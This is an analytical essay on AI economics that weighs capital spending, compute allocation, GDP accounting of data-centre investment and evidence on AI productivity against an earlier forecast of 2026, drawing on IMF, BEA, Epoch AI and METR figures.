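Circular financing makes demand hard to judge. If a supplier invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the AI company fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a major customer.

OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft was partly like this in 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a blog series that draws on leaked accounts, OpenAI had $13.1 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs that year. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. That is more than OpenAI's revenue, so investors' money must have paid for part of what Microsoft earned from OpenAI.

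The older businesses that fund the investment have also slowed. Google Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 19% in the first. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day after it announced its results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chittum calls it the worst trading day in the company's history. AI developers have also made long-term commitments while their own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn warned about Anthropic.

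Defenders of the spending say customers want more computing power than anyone can supply. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48% in the third quarter, and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 analysis that found demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to process them. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

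A shortage proves that people are using the chips already installed, but not that they pay enough to cover the cost, because some of the heaviest users are spending investors' money. The best evidence for the optimists is Anthropic, whose revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its compute bill. However, OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns, which supports the pessimists.

The spending will reduce profits more in later years, because companies depreciate equipment over several years. If the four companies do spend $1 trillion in 2027, and three-quarters of their capex from 2024 to 2027 is for AI, depreciation on those AI assets would be about $225 billion a year by 2028, or $320 billion if servers last four years. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $130 billion. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the four companies also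 earn money from AI through advertising and other cloud customers. But depreciation excludes electricity and staff, and AI developers keep part of their revenue to cover their own costs.

Sales would probably have to double or triple in two years for the investment to pay off. Recent growth has been much faster than that, so the spending isn't obviously irrational. But one or two years of flat sales would leave the companies with far more capacity than they could use profitably. This risk isn't just theoretical, since OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly flat for two months in autumn 2026.

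### Who uses the computing power

The $92 billion yearly cost of the 2026 capex is a better figure to compare with the cost of a training run. If 70% to 80% of it goes to AI, that is $64 billion to $74 billion a year, enough for about 300 runs at $240 million each. Adjusting for depreciation and non-AI spending therefore reduces the original ratio of 3,000 by a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 300 depends on what the chips are used for.

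The leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that chips with a combined computing power of about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured in operations per second.

| User | H100 equivalents (millions) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 11% |
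| Anthropic | 1 or more | 6% or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 | 4% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab | about 2.4 | about 15% |
| All other uses | about 10 | a little over 60% |

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but about half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, which rents much of that capacity to other companies. Meta used a large part of its chips to recommend posts and choose advertisements. Other likely users include smaller language-model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and developers of AI for images, biology and robotics. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, and the figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because neither company clearly separates its AI lab from the rest of its business.

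The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% and keep growing at those relative rates, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that quadrupling computing power every year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, which it thinks would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

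### Experiments, final runs and inference

Even at the leading developers, final training runs are a small part of compute spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* give the totals for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Year | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | 0.4 |
| 2024 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
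| 2025 | 16.3 | 6.8 |
| 2026 | about 50 (planned) | nearly 19 in nine months |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the company's planned figure for 2026 in court testimony. Anthropic's nine-month figure combines $8.9 billion in the first half with nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

In a separate 2025 study, Epoch AI attributed about $5 billion of OpenAI's 2024 spending to research and development and about $2 billion to inference. It concluded that most of the research money went to experiments rather than to the final runs of released models. EA Crux Project's *Compute (AI Capabilities)* credits Epoch AI with a different split, with $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. These total $5.8 billion, a billion less than the total in the table, and the $3 billion for training must include much more than final runs.

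Training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest known run of the period, took more than 10^26 FLOP. If it took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have cost $330 million to $500 million at late-2024 rental prices, or 5% to 7% of OpenAI's compute spending for the year.

Experiments cost so much because a mistake in a final run is expensive. Before committing to one, developers train many smaller models to compare methods and mixtures of data. They repeat the promising tests with larger models, since some methods work differently at scale. Other runs fail or produce models that are never released. Researchers also use existing models to write training material for new ones and to test them.

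Anthropic also spent most of its compute budget on research and development in the first half of 2026. Of the $8.9 billion total, less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic therefore spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers, against $16.3 billion of revenue.

Anthropic doesn't say how much of the research money went on final training runs, but it disclosed that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOP, which makes an estimate possible. If it trained five models in the half-year at $240 million each, they would have cost $1.2 billion, or 13% of the compute bill. The share would be lower because many of its models used well under 10^26 FLOP, though one or two very large models would raise it. A tenth of the bill seems a reasonable guess.

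The totals Anthropic disclosed already include reinforcement learning, so it explains less of the gap than one might expect. It may still make a run more expensive than its FLOP count suggests, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task, and the chips often wait for data from memory while it does. An hour of chip time therefore produces fewer operations than when the model learns from existing text.

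In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $770 million a week on compute, enough for three $240 million runs every week. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that developers regularly publish how they allocate compute. It also estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute and AI-driven research about 12% in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may not be typical, and the two categories may overlap.

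These shares roughly account for the remaining factor of 300. If the five leading developers use a little under 40% of AI computing power, and a tenth of that goes to final training runs, the capacity bought in 2026 is enough for about a dozen $240 million runs a year, or two or three per company. Each step is approximate, but training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars are consistent with investment of hundreds of billions.

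### Fine-tuning, longer thinking and capital for fabs

In the 2024 chapter of his forecast, Kokotajlo predicted that companies would spend their money on fine-tuning and experimenting with existing models instead of training bigger ones. He was right that most of the money would not go to the largest training run. OpenAI's computing power grew from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 400,000 a year later, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments. But companies also kept scaling up, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI and xAI were both training much larger models, which they released early in 2025.

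In his chapter on 2025, Kokotajlo predicted that the exciting work would have shifted from making models bigger to making them run longer before they answer, often with several copies dividing up a task. This is one of the forecast's best predictions. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, in September 2024, slightly earlier than he expected, and by the end of 2025 every leading developer sold something similar. The shift has continued. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

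The forecast barely covers how longer thinking affects total spending. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers needs about ten times as much computation per answer as one that writes 1,000. A developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of longer thinking grows with every user and task. Moving from larger models to longer thinking therefore held down the size of training runs and increased the demand for chips. The cost of a given level of performance fell even faster than Kokotajlo expected, and companies responded by buying far more computing power.

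In his forecast for 2026, Kokotajlo described capital "pouring in" to the chip industry and its new fabs. TSMC's capital spending should about double, from about $30 billion in 2021 to between $60 billion and $64 billion in 2026. The four hyperscalers' capital spending rose about 5.5-fold over the same period and is now almost 12 times TSMC's. Kokotajlo was right that money would flow into fabs, but much more of it went into data centres and the chips inside them, which he hardly discussed.

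### What he underestimated

The forecast gives no figure for total AI investment, so its error can only be estimated indirectly. It claimed that the largest training runs of 2023 would take a significant fraction of chip output. If "significant" means at least a tenth, and the runs cost between $240 million and $900 million, the forecast implies an AI chip market of at most $2.4 billion to $9 billion a year, though its author may never have done this calculation. Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone was about $47.5 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2024, and roughly four-fifths of that came from AI chips. On that reading, the forecast underestimated the AI chip industry at least fourfold.

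He also underestimated how much a developer would spend beyond each training run. His framework, like Cotra's, was based on willingness to spend on a single run, which turned out to be a poor guide to a company's whole budget. Anthropic's annual rate of compute spending rose about 90-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $40 billion, while training most of its models still took less than twice the compute he had forecast for the largest run of 2024.

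The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, Kokotajlo's later scenario, projects that in 2027 the leading developer will use 35% of its computing power for experiments, 20% for generating training data, and 5% to 10% for running the AI systems that do the research. Final training runs and outside customers would each get roughly 20%.

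## How AI investment enters GDP

The four largest cloud companies expect to spend about $320 billion more in 2026 than they did in 2025. An increase of that size raises GDP immediately, whether or not AI makes anyone more productive, because a data centre is itself something that economies produce. Economists usually calculate GDP by adding up what different buyers spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

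A data centre, like a hotel, counts as investment while companies are building and equipping it. If the data centre later stands empty, its owner loses money, but GDP for the years of construction stays the same. GDP also does not subtract depreciation, which is why it is called "gross", so a server that lasts five years adds as much as a bridge of the same price that lasts fifty.

The services that AI developers sell enter GDP differently. An American household's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign customer's counts as an export. When an American company pays for Claude, the payment is usually a cost of producing something else, so GDP rises only if the company produces more as a result. Kokotajlo's claim about 2026 was about AI products, and he doesn't discuss in his story how much the construction boom alone might add to growth.

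### What $320 billion does to growth

Growth is the change in GDP from one year to the next, so the contribution of AI investment depends on how much that investment rises. US GDP was roughly $31 trillion in 2025:

$320 billion ÷ $31 trillion ≈ 1.0%

If the companies spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, they would add nothing to growth, although their spending would still be more than 2% of GDP. If they spent $1 trillion, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, the increase would be about $270 billion, which would add less to growth than the 2026 increase did. A return to the 2025 level would subtract about a percentage point from growth, before allowing for imports.

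Imports greatly affect how much AI investment adds to GDP, because most of the money for a data centre goes on chips and servers, and American companies buy most of these from Asia and Mexico. Suppose a company imports a server for $40,000 and pays an American firm $10,000 to install it. Investment rises by $50,000 and imports by $40,000, so GDP rises by $10,000. Imports are subtracted only to remove foreign production that the investment figure already includes. Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that imports of computer chips weighed on growth. This is true of the trade figures taken alone, but the chips neither add to American GDP nor reduce it when they arrive.

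A reasonable guess at the import share starts from Alphabet's split of 65% equipment and 35% buildings. If companies import 90% of the equipment and none of the construction, imports make up just under 60% of the total. Subtracting them leaves a contribution to US growth of about 0.4 percentage points.

Imports cancel out for the world as a whole, because every import is another country's export. World GDP was a little under $120 trillion in 2025, so the full $320 billion is about 0.27% of it.

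Growth rates also exclude price increases. If the things these companies buy cost 20% more on average in 2026 than in 2025, their $730 billion buys only what $608 billion would have bought a year earlier, so the real increase is $195 billion.

| | Increase ($ billion) | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the four companies' capex | 320 | 1.0% | 0.27% |
| The same, less 60% for imports | 130 | 0.4% | (imports cancel out) |
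| Rise in capex if prices went up 20% | 195 | 0.6% | 0.16% |
| The same, less 60% for imports | 78 | 0.25% | (imports cancel out) |

The 20% is only an example, and the actual figure could be much higher. If memory takes up 47% of these companies' 2026 capex, as TrendForce estimated, and costs three times as much on average as in 2025, the real increase is only about $90 billion, or less than 0.1% of world GDP. Statisticians also adjust in the other direction, by treating a faster chip at the same price as a price cut.

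The calculation leaves out several other things. The four companies build some of their data centres abroad, which doesn't count as American investment, but many other companies are building data centres too. The import adjustment is complicated because much of the price of an imported server is Nvidia's profit on a chip it designed in California. That profit is American output and should appear somewhere in the accounts, for instance as an export, but statisticians have difficulty tracing it. If they miss part of it, subtracting the server's full price understates the American contribution.

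### Why estimates range from most of US growth to almost none

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, made the most widely quoted calculation in autumn 2025. He used two investment categories from the national accounts, information processing equipment and software. Together they made up only about 4% of GDP, but their increase equalled 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Without that increase, he calculated, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%.

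Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used a broader set of categories and a longer period. They found that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025, or 39% of the total.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published two lower figures. In its January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), it said that a pickup in technology investment had added about 0.3 percentage points to annualized US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. In April, in *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), it put the contribution of AI-related technology investment at 0.5 percentage points for the whole year, about a quarter of US growth. The lowest estimate came from Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, who said in early 2026 that AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025 because so much of the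 money went to producers in Taiwan and Korea.

| Estimate | Period | Percentage points added to US growth | Are imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | About 1.5 | No |
| St. Louis Fed | First three quarters of 2025 | About 1 | No |
| IMF, April 2026 | 2025 | 0.5 | Probably, within a model |
| IMF, January 2026 | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3 | Unclear |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | About 0 | Yes |

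Most of the disagreement is over how much to subtract for imports. Subtracting 60% from the St. Louis figure leaves 0.4 points, midway between the two IMF estimates, while subtracting 90% leaves 0.1, close to Hatzius's view. The categories also matter, because equipment and software include ordinary office computers and accounting programs that companies would have bought anyway.

Furman's 92% is also so high partly because the economy grew slowly in that half-year. A contribution expressed as a share of growth becomes very large whenever growth is weak. According to the figures in Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, the US economy grew at an annual rate of just 0.2% in the fourth quarter of 2025. If AI investment had contributed half a point in that quarter, one could say that it was responsible for 250% of growth. (The IMF in fact judged that the high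 import share had offset the effect of technology spending on GDP in that quarter.)

Statisticians have since revised their growth estimates for the first half of 2025 too. Brown's figures show growth of 0.1% in the first quarter and 4% in the second, an average of about 2%, compared with about 1.6% when Furman made his calculation. If his technology categories still contributed 1.5 percentage points, their share of growth falls from 92% to about 75%. It is therefore safer to state the contribution in percentage points than as a share of growth.

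Furman's 92% is the share of the measured increase that fell into two categories. It doesn't measure what would have happened without them, and Furman did not claim that the economy would have stood still without the boom. He thought that interest rates and electricity prices would then have been lower, and that additional growth elsewhere might have made up for about half of what AI investment contributed.

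### The latest US figures

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the most recent quarter with official data, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. These figures come from *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. Investment, consumer spending and government spending all contributed to growth, and imports increased more than in the second quarter.

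The BEA's first estimate, a month earlier, had been 3.4%. It showed business investment growing at an annual rate of 12.7% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Investment in information processing equipment grew by 37.4%, in software by 9.6% and in research and development by 7.5%.

Furman's method can be applied roughly to these numbers. If equipment and software are still about 4% of GDP, split evenly, then:

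(0.02 × 37.4) + (0.02 × 9.6) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

That is a little over a quarter of the 3.4%, and probably too low, because equipment has been growing much faster than the rest of the economy. If imports make up 60% of the equipment and none of the software, the contribution falls to about 0.5 points. The economist James Hamilton reached a similar conclusion, without giving a figure, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). He called AI investment "gangbuster" but its net contribution more modest because of imports. He attributed most of the improvement over the second quarter to inventories, the goods companies have produced but not yet sold.

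AI investment was therefore not the main reason that growth sped up in that quarter. Growth was strong but not extraordinary, since Hamilton puts the US average since 1947 at 3.1%. The revision from 3.4% to 4.3% was almost as large as the entire gross contribution calculated above. An effect of half a point is hard to detect in a single quarter when the growth estimate can change by nearly twice that in a month.

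Demand in the United States grew faster than output. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together rose 5.8% in the third quarter, according to the BEA, and foreign producers met some of the increase.

### Share prices and crowding out

The AI boom can also raise consumption, because rising share prices make shareholders richer and some of them spend more. Economists often assume that each extra dollar of share wealth leads to 2 to 4 cents of extra spending a year. If the boom added $5 trillion to the value of American households' shares, households would spend $100 billion to $200 billion more a year, or 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP. That is about as much as the four companies' additional investment contributes after imports. The $5 trillion is an illustration, because nobody can separate the effect of AI on share prices from everything else that moves them.

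Consumer spending grew strongly in the third quarter of 2026, by 3.8% on the first estimate, even though the war in the Middle East had raised fuel prices. That is consistent with a wealth effect but doesn't prove one. Share prices, like investment, add to growth only while they keep rising, and a fall would subtract from it. In a scenario cited by the IMF, a moderate fall in AI share prices combined with a general tightening of credit would lower world growth in 2026 by 0.4 points, which is more than the investment boom contributes in the worked example.

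AI investment can also take resources away from other producers. House building is the most likely American example. Housing investment fell by 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, its sixth fall in seven quarters. Rainey says data centres displaced home building, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres compete with home buyers for credit. The two kinds of building also compete for some of the same workers. In January the IMF expected the technology boom to push up underlying interest rates, especially in the United States. But energy prices and large government deficits also pushed up interest rates in 2026, so it isn't clear how much of the fall in house building is due to AI.

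The IMF's October report lists resources that the AI boom has made scarcer. Spending on chips, data centres and power has increased demand for capital goods, construction, land, energy and skilled labour before AI has made the wider economy more productive, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), an article on the report in the Chinese financial newspaper 中国证券报. The clearest case is memory chips, which data centres have taken from phone and PC makers. Each phone that isn't built as a result offsets part of the GDP that a server adds, but the simple accounting estimates of AI's contribution don't subtract this loss.

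### World growth did not accelerate

The 2021 forecast said that AI products would not yet have accelerated world GDP growth by 2026. The best test is the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), which puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

| Year | World GDP growth | US GDP growth |
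|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 6.5% | About 6% |
| 2022 | About 3.6% | About 2.5% |
| 2023 | About 3.5% | About 2.9% |
| 2024 | 3.3–3.5% | 2.8% |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| 2026 (IMF forecast) | 3.1% | 2.3% |

Growth was exceptionally fast in 2021 because economies were recovering from the pandemic, so it is a poor baseline. But world growth in every year since 2022 has also been below the 2000–2019 average, which was 3.7% a year according to NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth*. US growth in 2026 may be 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points higher than the table shows, because the IMF made its forecast before the strong third-quarter data came out, but it would still be below the 2024 rate.

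Kokotajlo's claim would still have been correct without the war that began at the end of February 2026 and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route. The IMF estimates that the closure reduced world growth by only about 0.3 percentage points, after allowing for higher oil production elsewhere and the use of stored oil. Adding that back gives growth of 3.4%, the same as the IMF would have forecast in April without the war.

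How the IMF weights countries makes little difference. Its main figure uses purchasing power, which gives the United States about 15% of the world economy. At market exchange rates the American share is about 26%, so an American boom counts for more. Even on that measure, world growth was 2.8% in both 2024 and 2025, and the IMF forecast in April that it would slow to 2.6% in 2026.

But AI investment did contribute to world growth. According to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026), the IMF raised its 2026 forecast slightly in October, largely because of strong investment in AI infrastructure. The half point of US growth that the IMF attributes to AI investment in 2025 equals about 0.13 points of world growth at market exchange rates, before counting the gains in Asia. Capital spending figures give nearly the same result, since the four companies'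 spending rose by $163 billion in 2025, or about 0.15% of world GDP.

The IMF gives no separate figure for AI's contribution to world growth in 2025, but its April analysis implies a rough upper limit of 0.45 percentage points. The IMF attributed 0.6 points of growth to events it had not foreseen a year earlier. About a quarter of that came from tariffs doing less damage than expected, and the rest came from AI investment, government spending, easier credit and a weaker dollar combined.

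An effect of 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points is hard to detect in world GDP growth. The IMF revised its estimate of 2025 growth by a similar amount, from 3.3% in January 2026 to 3.5% in October. For investment alone to make the world economy grow one percentage point faster, annual spending would have to rise by about $1.2 trillion every year, nearly four times the increase the four companies planned for 2026.

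Kokotajlo's claim that any effect of AI on GDP in 2024 would be too small to detect also holds up. The four companies' capex rose by $96 billion that year, or about 0.3% of US GDP before subtracting imports and 0.1% of world GDP. By 2025, the claim would have been harder to defend for the United States. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) found that investment in information technology had reached its highest share of US output since 2001.

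The effect is obvious in the GDP figures of some of the countries that make the hardware. South Korea's economy grew at an annual rate of 7.5% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with the IMF's forecast of 1.8%. The July edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to exports of chips and AI hardware. The four largest net exporters of such hardware, Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia, beat the IMF's forecasts for that quarter by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points.

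These gains went to few countries. 32 economies account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in the IMF's April report. In *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, Kurtenbach (2026) notes that the October report describes growth as being "reallocated across countries". Energy importers that sell little to the AI industry have done worst. World growth can therefore stay the same while AI changes which economies are growing. Kokotajlo doesn't mention this possibility in the forecast.

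The IMF does not expect a sudden acceleration either. Its July forecast assumed that the AI boom would slow and productivity would get no additional boost, according to the *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026). The IMF has also modelled a scenario in which AI investment pays off better and sooner than expected. In the October version, described by 中国证券报, world GDP would be 0.6% higher by 2029 than in the main forecast, or about 0.2 percentage points of additional growth a year over three years. The January report gave a range of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year in the medium term, depending on how quickly businesses adopt AI and how well prepared countries are to use it.

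## What AI does to the output of workers and firms

Building data centres raises GDP even if nobody benefits from using them. AI can also raise GDP by helping workers and firms produce more. In the 2026 chapter of *What 2026 looks like*, AI assistants finally work for "various serious economic tasks", and some workers have lost their jobs to automation, though Kokotajlo thought job losses on that scale had many precedents. The tasks he had in mind were modest, and his examples of what people in 2022 hoped an assistant would do were buying a USB stick online and building a professor's personal website.

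AI agents now do much harder work than that, but it is less clear how much more their users produce. Programmers who use AI write several times as much code, but they release only slightly more software, and most executives see no effect on their firm's productivity.

### Experiments on single tasks

Most of the early evidence came from experiments in which researchers randomly chose who could use AI. Researchers at GitHub, which sells the programming assistant Copilot, asked 95 developers to write a small web server, and those with Copilot finished 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, found that the result of this one two-hour exercise had become the most repeated productivity figure in the literature.

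Experiments in ordinary workplaces found smaller gains. MIT Sloan reports that developers at three technology companies completed about a quarter more tasks when given a coding assistant. Less experienced developers used it more and gained more. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for short writing assignments by about 40%. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that customer-support agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant.

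AI also helped with only some tasks in an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group employees, described in *Does AI Actually Increase Productivity?* (Brody, 2025). On a problem the researchers had chosen because it was too hard for the model, consultants with AI were less likely to get the right answer. All these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures are too old to show how much today's models speed up a task.

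METR's 2025 trial used more realistic work. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose tasks from projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Neither result rules out zero effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

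METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one admitted to avoiding work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

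In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had expected to finish much faster with AI. The developers were willing to do even these tasks by hand, so the data probably still exclude the tasks where AI helps most.

Other methods give much higher numbers. METR (2026) analyzed how seven of its technical staff used Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated that AI sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a rough upper limit, because people give AI the work it does best and take on extra work they would otherwise have skipped.

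METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might not matter much to the project.

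Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

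The 19% slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore out of date, and METR believes developers now gain more from AI than they did then. No experiment has measured how much more, and such an experiment is becoming harder to run because developers are increasingly reluctant to work without AI.

### From code to finished software

Records from a whole company avoid some of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

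The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among developers at the company whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46.

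The rest of the increase reached all developers at the same time in early 2026. Better models, automated code review, or something unrelated to AI may have caused it. He and colleagues therefore put the full effect of AI between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Two stricter statistical methods give average gains of only 14% to 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. However, these methods tend to understate a gain that grows as people use AI more.

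The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers probably did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise, so quality did not drop suddenly, although this measure misses many defects and code that will be hard to maintain later.

The additional output was also cheap. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026. That is about $37 for each additional pull request if AI caused the whole increase, or about $61 if it caused only a 1.46-fold increase. By comparison, an engineer who costs $15,000 and produces 21 pull requests a month costs about $700 per pull request.

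Few companies are likely to do as well as this one, which did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. AI use raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while the lightest users gained nothing.

A pull request is only a step towards a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, through to the release of finished software. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

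| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but only the figure for commits includes agents that work alone. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers did not estimate how these agents affect releases because the agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases but is still much larger.

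Developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have adopted it because they were about to start a big project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Their data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues examined new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, but their total use in the first three months after release did not rise on any of the four sites. A growing share of new apps has hardly any users.

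### Whole projects for paying customers

Customers care about the finished work, not the amount of code written to produce it. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the freelancer's.

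In October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

That improvement can make the difference between losing and saving money. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while an AI attempt and a careful check of the result cost $80 together. A client who tries AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails will pay, on average:

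expected cost = $80 + (share of attempts that fail × $600)

At a success rate of 2.5%, this comes to $665, so trying AI wastes money. At 21% it falls to $554, and at 41.3% to $432, a saving of 28%. Even at 41.3%, somebody has to check every project, because more than half of the attempts fail.

The index shows that Kokotajlo was right about serious economic tasks, but it does not measure how many clients have switched to AI. It also covers only one part of a freelancer's job, leaving out finding the client, agreeing on what the client wants and the revisions that are often needed. Nearly all the productivity studies use data from before November 2026, so any effect of models this capable on firms' output is still mostly unmeasured.

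### What firms and registers show

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% said their firm used AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, 18% of firms said they used AI in December 2025, up from about 5% in February 2024, and 21% expected to use it within six months. The two surveys ask different questions, and different mixes of firms answer them.

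How much people use AI matters more for output than whether a firm uses it. The executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their speed during those hours, it would save them 1.5 hours, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week.

Unsurprisingly, then, 89% of the executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. They expected AI to raise productivity over the next three years by an average of 1.4%, or 2.25% at American firms, both of which are less than 1% a year.

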